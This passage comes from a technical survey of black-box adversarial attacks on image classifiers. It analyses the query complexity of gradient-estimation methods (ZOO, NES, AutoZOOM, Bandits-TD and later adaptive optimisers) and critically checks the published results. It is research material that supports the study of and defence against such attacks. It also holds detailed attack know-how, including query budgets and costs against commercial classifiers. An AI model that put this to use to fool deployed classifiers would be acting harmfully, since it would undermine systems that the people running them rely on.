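Shamir (2015), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback*, removed it by returning to the symmetric estimate. At the origin, ‖δu‖ − ‖−δu‖ = 0, so the estimate is zero, which is the correct gradient of the smoothed function there.

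His proof for general Lipschitz losses rests on a property of high-dimensional spheres called concentration of measure. Consider f(x + δu) as a function of the direction u alone. It changes by at most δL per unit of distance on the sphere, and a function like that is almost constant over most of a high-dimensional sphere. The probability that it differs from its average by more than s is at most

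2·exp(−c·d·s²/(δL)²),

where c is a numerical constant. A typical deviation is therefore about δL/√d. Both queried values lie about that close to the same average, so their squared difference is of order (δL)²/d. Multiplying by (d/2δ)² gives dL², up to a constant. The argument fails for the one-sided estimate because the value at the centre of the sphere need not be close to the values on its surface. For ‖x‖ at the origin, it is δ below all of them.

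The regret is of order RL√(dT) for every convex Lipschitz loss, smooth or not. Agarwal and colleagues had used the same estimate five years earlier. To reach this regret, their algorithm needed only a longer step, R/(L√(dT)) instead of R/(dL√T), and a better analysis.

### The lower bound

Duchi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. On a ball of radius R, after T ≥ d rounds with two values each, every algorithm has an expected simple regret of at least

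RL√d/(24√T)

on some problem in the class, where L now bounds the root-mean-square length of the random gradients.

In the hard problems, each round draws a random vector X, and the loss at x is the linear function ⟨x, X⟩. The mean of X has entries of equal size but unknown signs, so the learner must work out d signs to find the minimum. A learner who saw X would get a noisy reading of every sign in each round. Two function values give only two weighted sums of the entries of X, and so roughly 2/d as much information about each sign. A learner who sees only these values therefore needs about d/2 times as many rounds.

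The same argument covers m values per round, and the bound then depends on the total number of values, mT. For an upper bound, Duchi and colleagues showed that averaging the estimates from m random directions reaches accuracy ε after about (1 + d/m)/ε² rounds, or (m + d)/ε² directional measurements in total. This total varies by less than a factor of two as m goes from 1 to d, so a learner gets about the same guarantee from many steps along rough gradient estimates as from a few steps along accurate ones.

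With one value per round and noise of fixed variance, no learner can guarantee simple regret below order d/√T. Reaching simple regret ε therefore takes at least order d²/ε² queries, compared with d/ε² when the learner sees two values per round. This gap is specific to non-linear losses. For linear losses on a ball, one value per round achieves simple regret of order √(d/T), up to logarithmic factors.

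The regret also depends on the shape of the permitted set. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ρ, the set is a cube and R is ρ√d. This gives a simple regret of order ρLd/√T, which matches the order of the lower bound for cubes. Reaching a simple regret of ε on a cube therefore takes on the order of d²(ρL)²/ε² queries, even with two-point feedback.

None of these lower bounds applies to an unchanging function without noise. If every round had the same linear loss, d + 1 queries would determine it. The √(dT) bound holds because X is new in each round, whereas someone attacking a fixed classifier queries the same function every time.

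### Losses that change slowly

Losses can also drift, a case between a fixed loss and one drawn afresh each round. A common measure of drift is the gradient variation V_T, the sum over rounds of the largest squared change in the gradient from one round to the next. *Beating Bandits in Gradually Evolving Worlds* (2013), by Chiang and colleagues, showed that a learner with two-point feedback can have regret that grows with √V_T instead of √T.

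Their learner picks one coordinate at random in each round and measures the slope along it with two queries. It keeps a table of the latest slope measured in each coordinate. The gradient estimate is this table plus a correction in the chosen coordinate, equal to d times the difference between the new slope and the recorded one. If the loss has barely changed, the correction is small, and so is the noise. But the learner picks each coordinate only about once in d rounds, so the recorded slopes are usually out of date, which puts extra factors of d into the bound.

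In *Improved Dimension Dependence for Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Variation*, Yu, Yan and Zhao (2026) kept the algorithm for convex losses and analysed these gaps more carefully. For smooth convex losses, they reduced the regret bound from d²√V_T to d^(3/2)·√V_T, up to logarithmic factors. For α-strongly convex losses, they also stabilised the step sizes and reduced the bound from (d²/α)·log V_T to (d/α)·log V_T.

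In the convex case, this helps only when the drift is very small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d^(3/2)·√V_T is smaller than √(dT) only if V_T is below T/d². With ten dimensions, the average squared change in the gradient must be less than 0.01 per round. For the 268,203 pixel values of an Inception v3 input, it must be less than about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Yu and colleagues also prove a bound of order √(dF_T) + d, where F_T measures the total loss of the best fixed point. In the worst case, this bound is still of order √(dT).

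A fixed classifier does not drift, but the gradient still changes as the attacker alters the image. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry reuse old gradient information for a similar reason in their Bandits-TD attack.

### Guarantees without convexity

The margin loss of a neural network is not convex, so an algorithm may get stuck in a local minimum, a case that convex theorems do not cover. It can still guarantee finding a point where the gradient is small.

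For a β-smooth loss, a step of size η along the estimate g satisfies

f(x − ηg) ≤ f(x) − η⟨∇f(x), g⟩ + (β/2)η²‖g‖².

Suppose that δ is small enough for f to look linear between the queries. Averaged over the random direction, ⟨∇f(x), g⟩ is ‖∇f(x)‖², and ‖g‖² is d‖∇f(x)‖². With η = 1/(dβ), the loss therefore falls by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2dβ) per step on average. If the starting loss is Δ above the minimum, the total fall cannot exceed Δ. The average squared gradient norm over N steps is then at most

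2dβΔ/N.

The proof never uses convexity. A large gradient always lets the learner reduce the loss, and the loss can fall by only a limited amount.

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, prove a complete version with Gaussian directions and a finite radius. Without noise, they bound the expected squared gradient norm by 24(d + 4)βΔ/N, so making it at most ε takes on the order of d/ε queries. They credit this result to Nesterov. Their own contribution is the noisy case, which takes on the order of d/ε² queries if both values in a pair share the same noise. White-box gradient descent needs about 1/ε steps without noise, so having only function values increases the count by a factor of d.

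In these query counts, ε bounds the squared length of the gradient. Halving the bound on the length means dividing ε by four, which takes four times as many queries without noise and sixteen times as many with noise.

The bound covers the average over all steps, so some steps may have much larger gradients. The learner cannot pick the step with the smallest gradient because it never observes the true gradient. Ghadimi and Lan therefore return the point from a randomly chosen step, whose expected squared gradient norm is the average, up to weighting. To make a bad draw less likely, they run the method several times, estimate the gradient at each returned point with further queries, and keep the point with the smallest estimate.

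Attack papers usually cite this kind of guarantee because it does not assume convexity, but it is weak for an attacker because it doesn't bound the loss. If a two-class classifier's raw score for the correct class is 20 higher than for the other, the difference between the two probabilities is almost 1, close to the worst possible margin loss. The slope of that difference with respect to the gap in raw scores is only about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so unless the raw scores themselves are extremely steep, the gradient is already tiny at the unaltered image. The theorem's conclusion would hold there before the attacker made any queries. Using raw scores for the loss removes this flattening, but the search can still end at a local minimum where the classifier still picks the correct class.

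Ghadimi and Lan also assume that the loss is smooth and the search is unconstrained. Many networks have kinks, and an attacker has to stay within the perturbation budget. At the edge of the permitted set, the best available image may have a large gradient pointing out of the set, so finding a small gradient isn't the right goal.

### When a classifier gives two-point feedback

In the adversarial bandit setting, two-point feedback is an extra assumption, because the loss could change before the next query. An attacker can normally get it by querying the classifier twice. If the classifier is fixed and deterministic, submitting x + δu and then x − δu returns two values of the same function. The attacker can also query more points, up to the query budget, without the function changing.

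The advantage of using two values depends on any noise being the same in both, so that it cancels in the subtraction. If each value has independent noise of variance σ², the noise adds d²σ²/(2δ²) to the average squared length of the estimate. With d = 10, σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 5,000, compared with about 10 for a noiseless loss with L = 1. With independent noise, shrinking the radius δ makes the estimate worse, as it does with one-point feedback, and some defences add noise to a model's outputs for this reason. If the provider replaces the model between the two queries, the effect is similar.

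The classifier must also return scores, because two labels usually agree and their difference is then zero.

Without noise, an attacker can use fewer queries than the d/ε² implied by the √(dT) regret bound. For smooth convex losses, Nesterov's basic method needs on the order of d/ε queries. An accelerated version has an error of order d²/k² after k steps, so it needs about d/√ε queries. At d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, d/ε² gives 100,000 queries, d/ε gives 1,000 and d/√ε gives 100. All three counts grow linearly with d.

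### Rounded outputs

When a classifier is deterministic, only the rounding of its outputs limits how small an attacker can usefully make δ. Suppose the values of x² near x = 1 are rounded to two decimal places. At δ = 0.01, the two values round to 1.02 and 0.98, and the estimated slope is 2, which is correct. At δ = 0.003, they round to 1.01 and 0.99, and the estimate is 3.33. At δ = 0.002, both round to 1.00, and the estimate is zero. Repeating the query does not help because a deterministic model returns the same rounded value every time.

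High dimensions make this worse, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The two values typically differ by about 2δ‖∇f(x)‖/√d. For this to be as large as the rounding step q, the radius must be at least about

q√d/(2‖∇f(x)‖).

For Inception v3, with probabilities rounded to four decimal places and a gradient of length 1, the minimum radius is about 0.026. A model that reports every digit it computes still rounds its outputs. In 32-bit floating-point format, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which gives a minimum radius of about 0.000015.

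A larger radius reduces the effect of rounding but increases the bias from smoothing. Rounding changes the difference between two values by at most q, so it changes the estimate by at most dq/(2δ). If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, smoothing changes it by at most βδ. The sum of these two bounds is smallest at δ = √(dq/(2β)), where it equals √(2βdq). More queries do not lower this worst-case bound. Rounding errors often differ in sign between directions and partly cancel, so an attacker may do considerably better if the radius is large enough for the two rounded values to differ.

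The standard two-point theorems assume that the difference between the two function values is exact. *Inexact Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization and Applications* (2025) comes closer to the attacker's real problem because it allows function values with errors that do not average to zero. It also allows kinks in the function and convex constraints, such as a perturbation budget. However, it guarantees only that the method gets close to a stationary point, under a measure of closeness that the paper defines for this purpose.

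## The first gradient-estimation attacks on image classifiers: ZOO and NES

Most black-box attacks before 2017 relied on substitute models. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) instead estimated the target's own gradient from its scores, a few pixels at a time. A year later, Ilyas and colleagues used random directions in place of single pixels and reported far lower query counts. Both groups took their gradient estimators from optimisation theory, but neither proved how many queries an attack needs.

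### ZOO's loss and gradient estimate

ZOO adapts a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner that has no fixed perturbation budget. If x is the original image and t the class the attacker wants, the attack looks for an image z that minimises

‖z − x‖² + c·max(0, max over k ≠ t of log p_k(z) − log p_t(z)),

where p_k is the probability of class k. The first term keeps the change small. The second is zero once no class has a higher probability than t, and the constant c sets the balance between the two.

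Chen and colleagues found the logarithms essential because they counteract the flattening of the margin loss when one class has nearly all the probability. The network computes its probabilities by exponentiating the raw scores and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This sum cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, leaving the difference between the raw scores. An attacker who sees enough digits of the probabilities can therefore recover that difference.

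To estimate the slope for pixel value i, ZOO changes that value alone by h = 0.0001 in both directions and computes

[f(z + h·e_i) − f(z − h·e_i)]/(2h),

where f is the whole objective and e_i is the unit vector for that pixel value. For Inception v3's 268,203 pixel values, a full gradient takes 268,204 queries with one-sided differences and 536,406 with ZOO's symmetric ones. An attack may need hundreds of gradient steps, so Chen and colleagues never compute a full gradient.

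ZOO uses stochastic coordinate descent instead. Each iteration picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and changes only those coordinates. Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, sets the size of each change. It divides a running average of a coordinate's slopes by the square root of a running average of their squares, so a coordinate with a steady slope moves by about the same amount whether the slope is steep or shallow.

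At 128 coordinates per iteration, one pass over an Inception v3 image would still take about 2,100 iterations. Chen and colleagues therefore search over a small noise image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which they enlarge to full size by bilinear interpolation and add to the original image. This reduces the number of values to choose by a factor of 87, to 3,072. Such a small space may contain no adversarial example, so for hard images they enlarge the noise image to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 during the run. In these larger spaces they also use importance sampling, which picks coordinates more often where the noise has already changed a lot, because they expect pixels near the main object to matter more than those in the corners.

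### ZOO's success rates and query costs

On MNIST, ZOO succeeded in every untargeted attack and 98.9% of targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the rates were 100% and 96.8%. ZOO's changes to the images were almost as small as those of the white-box attack, with an average Euclidean length of 1.50 against 1.48 for untargeted attacks on MNIST. Targeted attacks using substitute models succeeded much less often, at most 26.7% of the time on MNIST and 11.5% on CIFAR-10.

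Chen and colleagues report iterations and minutes but not query counts. On MNIST they allowed 3,000 iterations for each of up to nine values of c. At 256 queries per iteration, an attack on one 784-pixel image could take up to 6.9 million queries.

The ZOO paper also tested its attack on Inception v3 with 150 ImageNet photographs, using the 32 × 32 noise image and at most 1,500 iterations. The untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9%, with changes about three times as large in Euclidean length as the white-box attack's. The paper notes that 1,500 iterations measure only 192,000 slopes, fewer than the image has pixel values. However, each slope takes two queries, so the limit was 384,000 queries, more than a full one-sided gradient requires.

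Their targeted test on Inception v3 used a single photograph of a bagel, on which the untargeted attack had failed. ZOO made the network classify it as a grand piano after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling this took 17,403 iterations, and without enlarging the noise image the attack did not succeed within its limit of 20,000. The test shows that a targeted attack can work, but one image is too few to estimate how many queries it usually takes.

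Chen and colleagues give no query bound of their own, but they cite proofs that zeroth-order methods converge to a stationary point when the loss is smooth. These proofs don't cover Adam or a search space that grows during the run.

### The NES attack

Natural evolution strategies (NES) are optimisation methods that evaluate random points around a centre and move the centre towards the better ones. Ilyas and colleagues evaluate points x + σu around the current image x, where the entries of u are independent standard normal numbers and σ = 0.001. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to x is the expected value of f(x + σu)·u/σ, which is the Gaussian counterpart of the one-point estimate.

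Ilyas and colleagues draw the probes in opposite pairs. With n pairs, the estimate is

g = (1/(2nσ))·Σ [f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i)]·u_i.

This is an average of two-point estimates, up to a scaling factor. To see this, write one Gaussian vector as u = r·s, where r is its length and s is a unit vector. The direction s is uniform on the sphere and independent of r. Setting δ = σr, so that 1/σ = r/δ, turns the contribution of one pair into

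(1/(2σ))·[f(x + δs) − f(x − δs)]·r·s = (r²/d)·(d/(2δ))·[f(x + δs) − f(x − δs)]·s.

Everything after the factor r²/d is the two-point estimate with radius δ. Since r² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), the factor typically differs from 1 by only 0.3% for Inception v3, and the radius is close to σ√d, or about 0.52.

NES changes all pixels at once, so it produces larger differences in the classifier's output than changing a single pixel does, and these are less likely to be lost to rounding. If the gradient has length 1, a typical pixel has a slope of about 0.002. Changing one pixel by ZOO's 0.0001 in each direction then produces a difference of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is lost if the classifier reports four decimal places. The outputs for a pair of NES probes typically differ by about 0.002.

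After each estimate, the attack moves every pixel value by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its entry in g. It then projects the image back into the ℓ∞ ball by clipping any pixel that has moved more than 0.05 from its original value. The standard white-box method takes the same steps but uses the true gradient instead of an estimate.

### NES results on ImageNet

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 random ImageNet test images, each with a random target class, and allowed up to a million queries per image. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They note that one commercial classifier charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 and a million-query attack about $2,400.

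They also tested a version of the attack for attackers who see only the top class and its probability. It starts from a picture of the target class, then alternates between shrinking the permitted distance from the original photograph and using NES to raise the target's probability so that it remains the top class. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

A median of 11,550 queries is less than 5% of the number needed to estimate a single full gradient. Each step uses 50 queries, two for each of 25 random directions, so the median attack takes 231 steps. The average over these directions has a cosine similarity of only about √(25/d) with the true gradient, which is 0.01 for Inception v3 (1 would mean the same direction). If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, a sign step along this estimate lowers the loss by about 1% as much as a white-box step,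 which uses the sign of the true gradient. The 231 steps would then lower the loss by roughly as much as two white-box steps. Ilyas and colleagues also use momentum, which carries over part of each earlier estimate and so makes the later steps more accurate. The low query count is less surprising if, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry note, a few white-box steps often suffice.

Ilyas and colleagues use the theoretical result that g is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed loss's gradient. They also claim that a number of directions independent of d is enough to make the squared length of g close to the true gradient's with high probability. This is true of the list of n measured slopes, suitably scaled, but not of g. For a linear loss, the squared length of g averages (d + n + 1)/n times the true value, or about 10,700 times with these settings. The error does not affect the attack, because taking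 signs discards the length. Even a correct bound on the length would not bound the number of queries.

Ilyas and colleagues say their method needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. They don't compare it directly with ZOO, because ZOO uses the ℓ2 norm to measure changes to an image and runs for a fixed number of iterations.

### AutoZOOM

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) directly compared ZOO with a method that uses random directions. AutoZOOM keeps ZOO's loss, its use of Adam and its small noise image, but estimates the gradient from one query at the current image and one a step away in a random direction. Once it finds an adversarial example, it can average estimates from several directions per step to make the change to the image smaller. It enlarges the noise with either bilinear interpolation or the decoder of an autoencoder,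 a network trained to compress and rebuild images. Training the autoencoder takes no queries to the target model.

Tu and colleagues attacked Inception v3 using 50 ImageNet photographs and random target classes. In the last column below, the attack also had to reduce the change to the photograph below a fixed size.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Mean queries to a small change |
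|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, bilinear | 76% | 2,226,405 | 2,296,294 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 1,613,078 |
| AutoZOOM, bilinear | 100% | 14,229 | 15,064 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 14,915 |

With bilinear interpolation, AutoZOOM needed 156 times fewer queries than ZOO. Both methods searched a space of the same reduced dimension, so dimension reduction cannot explain the difference. The standard bounds cannot explain it either, because for a linear loss with gradient b, an unbiased estimate from one random coordinate has the same average squared length, d‖b‖², as one from a random direction.

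Adam's step size probably explains much of this speedup. Let d′ be the number of values in the noise image. ZOO uses 2d′ queries to update every value once, moving each by about one step. AutoZOOM moves every value after each pair of queries. Most of this movement is noise, but on average about 1/√d′ of a step goes in the right direction, so after 2d′ queries each value has made about √d′ steps of progress. AutoZOOM should therefore be about √d′ times faster if both methods use the same step size, and Tu and colleagues started both with the same value. This predicts a factor of 14 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 55 on ImageNet. The measured factors with bilinear interpolation were 14 to 22 on MNIST, 12 to 16 on CIFAR-10 and 156 on ImageNet. If this explanation is right, ZOO would have needed far fewer queries with a larger step size.

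Tu and colleagues justify the smaller search space with the √(d/T) convergence rate, under which the number of queries is proportional to d. Their test results fit this only loosely. They cut the dimension by 75% on MNIST and by about 94% on CIFAR-10, but used only 35–40% fewer queries. On ImageNet they cut it by almost 99% and used at least 95% fewer queries. Without the cut, the ImageNet attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

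Searching a smaller space also loses part of the gradient. For smooth losses, the expected fall per step was at least ‖∇f‖²/(2dβ). Within a subspace of dimension d′, ‖∇f‖² becomes the squared length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace, and d becomes d′. A random subspace keeps on average a fraction d′/d of the squared length, so the two changes cancel and the attacker gains nothing. Enlarged noise images help only if they keep more than this fraction, as they may when neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes.

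Tu and colleagues' theorem bounds the estimator's mean squared error without assuming convexity. For one direction in a high-dimensional space, their best bound is about 4‖∇f‖². The zero vector would have an error of exactly ‖∇f‖², so the theorem does not show that a single estimate is better than the zero vector. A single estimate is very poor, and the method works because the errors average out over many steps, but the theorem does not bound the number of steps.

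### Adaptive optimisers from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on the update rule and on getting more out of each query. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease*, changed one line of ZO-AdaMM, an earlier method that applies an Adam-style update to estimated gradients. If g_t is the gradient estimate at step t, ZO-AdaMM keeps the running averages

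m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t and v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

and moves each coordinate by an amount proportional to m_t/√v_t. The new method, R-AdaZO, replaces g_t² with m_t². Because m_t averages many noisy estimates, it has much less variance than g_t, and its square should reflect the true slopes better.

Their attack test used one MNIST image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Averaged over five runs, R-AdaZO needed about 2,900 iterations, compared with 15,500 for ZO-AdaMM and 15,600 for ZO-RMSProp, another adaptive method.

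Here too, step size may account for most of the gain. When noise dominates, averaging with β₁ = 0.9 divides the variance by (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) = 19. This shrinks the denominator √v_t by a factor of √19, so R-AdaZO's steps are about 4.4 times as long as ZO-AdaMM's. The measured speed-up was 5.4 times in the attack and between 2.5 and 4.3 times in the other experiments. Shu and colleagues mention the longer steps as an advantage, but they gave every method the same base learning rate instead of tuning it for each one, so we can't tell from the test whether R-AdaZO makes better use of its queries or only takes longer steps.

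They also prove that the average gradient norm converges, with a bound that improves on ZO-AdaMM's by a factor of up to 19^(1/4), or about 2.1. The theorem covers non-convex losses, but it concerns gradient size, not when an attack succeeds.

Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. They show that subtracting the loss at the current point is equivalent to subtracting a "baseline" in the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE, where baselines reduce noise. Their method, ZoAR, subtracts the average of recent function values instead, so it doesn't need to query the current point. It also reuses the probes from the last N iterations in every new estimate. This lowers the variance without extra queries but introduces a bias, because the older probes measured slopes around earlier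 points.

Their attack test also used MNIST and averaged five runs. ZoAR reduced the number of iterations from 6,530 to 1,100 with ZO-AdaMM's update rule, and from 2,330 to 856 with R-AdaZO's. With R-AdaZO's rule, the new baseline alone reduced the number to 1,240. The gain may be smaller with R-AdaZO because both methods remove some of the same noise.

Iteration counts like these are hard to compare across papers. ZO-AdaMM took 15,500 iterations in one paper and 6,530 in the other, although Qiu and colleagues say they follow the earlier set-up. The number of queries per iteration also varies between methods. R-AdaZO's test used three queries per iteration, so 2,900 iterations correspond to 8,700 queries. AutoZOOM averaged between 510 and 2,466 queries for targeted attacks on MNIST, though with a different loss and no fixed budget.

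MNIST is also too small to test how well these methods work in high dimensions. A full one-sided gradient for a 784-pixel image takes 785 queries, so R-AdaZO's 8,700 queries would be enough for eleven gradients. On Inception v3, they would cover about 3% of one.

Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, extend the averaged baseline and the reuse of queries to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. An optimiser can use it to take longer steps in directions where the loss curves gently. Computing the whole matrix by finite differences takes on the order of d² queries, or about 72 billion for Inception v3. Their method, ZoVH, estimates it from K random probes as

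(1/(K − 1))·Σ [(f(x + μu_k) − b)/μ²]·u_k·u_kᵀ,

where μ is the probing scale and b is the average of the K function values. Chen and colleagues had already tried a cheaper use of curvature in ZOO. They estimated the second derivative along each chosen coordinate and took Newton steps, but these were usually slower than Adam and produced larger changes to the image.

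## An attack built on bandit optimisation: Bandits-TD

Apart from momentum, the NES attack estimates the gradient from scratch at every step. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry treated estimating the gradient as a separate bandit problem, in which the attacker keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each pair of queries. Their attack, Bandits-TD, also uses two gradient priors, meaning what the attacker knows about the likely gradient before making any queries. The T refers to a prior about how the gradient changes over time, and the D to one about the image data.

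An attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. *Prior Convictions: Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Bandits and Priors* reports a test that moved a random 20% of the pixel values in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and the rest up or down at random. About half of the random moves were correct by chance, so about 60% of all the moves were correct. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, one such step made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

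### Guessing the gradient as a bandit problem

Let J(x) be the classifier's training loss on image x, which the attacker wants to raise, and let b_t be the gradient of J at the image in round t. The learner's action is a guess g at the direction of b_t. Its loss is the negative inner product

f_t(g) = −⟨b_t, g/‖g‖⟩,

which is lowest when g points along the gradient. The learner is therefore searching over directions, not images. Because the image moves between rounds, f_t changes as well, even though the classifier is fixed.

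A latent vector v carries information from one round to the next and serves as the current guess. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a vector u with independent normal entries of variance 1/d, so that its length is close to 1.
2. Query the images x + s(v + δu) and x + s(v − δu), where s is a small number that turns a direction into a change to the image.
3. Compute Δ = [J(x + s(v + δu)) − J(x + s(v − δu))]/(sδ)·u and use it to update v.
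4. Move the image along v and project it back into the permitted set.

Measuring the slope of J along one guess takes two values, J at the shifted image and J(x). To compare two guesses, the learner subtracts one slope from the other. J(x) cancels, so the comparison takes two queries instead of three.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the update is an ordinary gradient step, v + ηΔ, and the image moves by h·v/‖v‖. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every entry of v stays between −1 and 1, and the learner uses an exponentiated-gradient step. It converts each entry v_i to a number p = (v_i + 1)/2 between 0 and 1, replaces p with

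p·e^(ηΔ_i) / (p·e^(ηΔ_i) + (1 − p)·e^(−ηΔ_i)),

and converts back. If v_i starts at 0 and ηΔ_i is 0.5, p rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and v_i to 0.46. Each pixel value then moves by h, up or down according to the sign of v_i. The paper's pseudocode gives Δ the opposite sign, which would turn v away from the gradient, so this is presumably a misprint.

If J is nearly linear between the two queries, Δ equals 2⟨b_t, u⟩u, which does not depend on v. The gradient step then makes v a running sum of two-point gradient estimates from all the images so far. The exponentiated-gradient step maps each entry of that sum into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. In effect, the attack is NES with momentum that does not decay and an image step after every pair of queries.

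In the ℓ∞ tests by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, the NES baseline had the same h of 0.01 but used 100 queries per step, so the bandit attack moved the image 50 times as often for the same number of queries. They tuned both methods by grid search, but the settings they list for NES don't include momentum. Adding momentum to NES might have reduced the bandit attack's advantage.

### The time prior and the data prior

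The time prior is the assumption that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Successive gradients along the path of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The estimate from the previous step is therefore still informative, and adding it to the new one reduces the noise.

If the gradient did not change, the cosine between v and the gradient after n pairs of queries would be about √(n/(n + d)). For Inception v3, this is 0.043 after 500 pairs, compared with 0.014 for an NES step that uses 50 pairs. In practice the gradient changes direction, so old estimates become less accurate. If successive gradients had a cosine of 0.9 (an angle of 26 degrees) and each turn were in a new direction, the similarity to the original gradient would fall to 0.48 after seven steps. The real decline may be slower, because the image has to stay inside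 a small ball. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that successive gradients remained correlated even for steps with a Euclidean length of 4, a typical size for the whole ℓ2 budget.

The data prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Bandits-TD divides the image into square tiles of k × k pixels and keeps one latent value per tile and colour channel, which cuts the dimension by a factor of k². The experiments used tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, which reduced 268,203 values to about 7,450. If the gradient stayed constant, an estimate from 500 pairs of queries would have a cosine of 0.25 with the tiled gradient, in which each tile holds the average slope of its pixels.

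The cosine with the true gradient is lower because averaging discards part of that gradient. As with AutoZOOM's small noise images, tiling helps only if it keeps more than 1/k² of the gradient's squared length, the fraction a random subspace of the same size would keep. The cosine between the tiled and true gradients must therefore exceed 1/k, or about 0.17. On 5,000 ImageNet images, this cosine stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

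They also checked whether the gradient was sparse, with most of it in a few coordinates. If it was, compressive sensing, a set of methods for recovering sparse signals, could reconstruct it from few measurements. But the gradients of Inception v3 were not sparse in the pixel basis, a wavelet basis or a basis built by principal component analysis.

### Results on ImageNet

The main test used 10,000 random ImageNet images and allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. The attacks were untargeted, so NES needed far fewer queries than in the targeted attacks of the previous section. Bandits-T is the version without tiling. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries.

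| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images where NES succeeded | Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandits-T | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,734 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandits-TD | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,526 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 | 5,367 |
| ℓ2 | Bandits-T | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 | 4,912 |
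| ℓ2 | Bandits-TD | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 | 3,120 |

An attack's average query count over its own successes can mislead, because it excludes the hard images on which the attack failed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Bandits-T averaged 1,214 queries on the images where NES succeeded, compared with 1,735 for NES. Over all its own successes, Bandits-T averaged 1,781, slightly more than NES. If Bandits-T succeeded on every image that NES did, the additional images it solved took about 5,900 queries on average, which raised its overall figure.

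For VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, under the ℓ2 norm, averaging over successes alone instead overstates the advantage of Bandits-TD. Its successful attacks averaged 594 queries, compared with 1,244 for NES, but it failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. With failures counted as 10,000 queries, the averages are 2,212 and 2,260. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry did not retune either attack for VGG16, which may explain the higher failure rate.

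Restricting the comparison to images where NES succeeded also has a problem, because these images suit NES. On VGG16, Bandits-TD averages 1,219 queries on them. This average cannot cover only successful attacks, because the total would then exceed the number of queries Bandits-TD used in all its successes. The column probably includes Bandits-TD's failures, counted at or near the query cap.

The abstract claims two to four times fewer queries and two to five times fewer failures, which roughly fits the Inception v3 figures. The text of the paper claims larger gains than its own table supports. It claims six times fewer failures under one norm and three times fewer under the other, but the table gives 4.8 and 2.2. It also claims five times fewer queries under ℓ2 on the images where NES succeeds, but the table gives 2.9.

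Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, reran the ℓ∞ comparison on 1,000 images and found a smaller gap between the bandit attack and NES. The bandit attack failed on 8.4% of images and averaged 1,339 queries when it succeeded, while NES failed on 13.2% and averaged 1,763. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the bandit attack was 1.4 times as query-efficient as NES, compared with 2.3 times for Bandits-TD in the original test. Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, failed on 0.5% and averaged 217 queries without estimating a gradient.

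### The least-squares theorem

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry justify the use of priors by arguing that NES is already nearly optimal without them. If the attacker measures the slope of J along n random directions, with n much smaller than d, many gradients fit the measurements. The least-squares estimate is the shortest of these gradients, and it equals the projection of the true gradient onto the span of the n directions. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, show that this projection gives the best direction that can be built from such measurements, as measured by squared cosine with the true gradient.

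The equivalence theorem in *Prior Convictions* compares least squares with NES. For a gradient b, it states that with probability at least 1 − p, the inner product of b with the least-squares estimate exceeds its inner product with the NES estimate by at most a constant times

√((n/d)·log³(n/p))·‖b‖².

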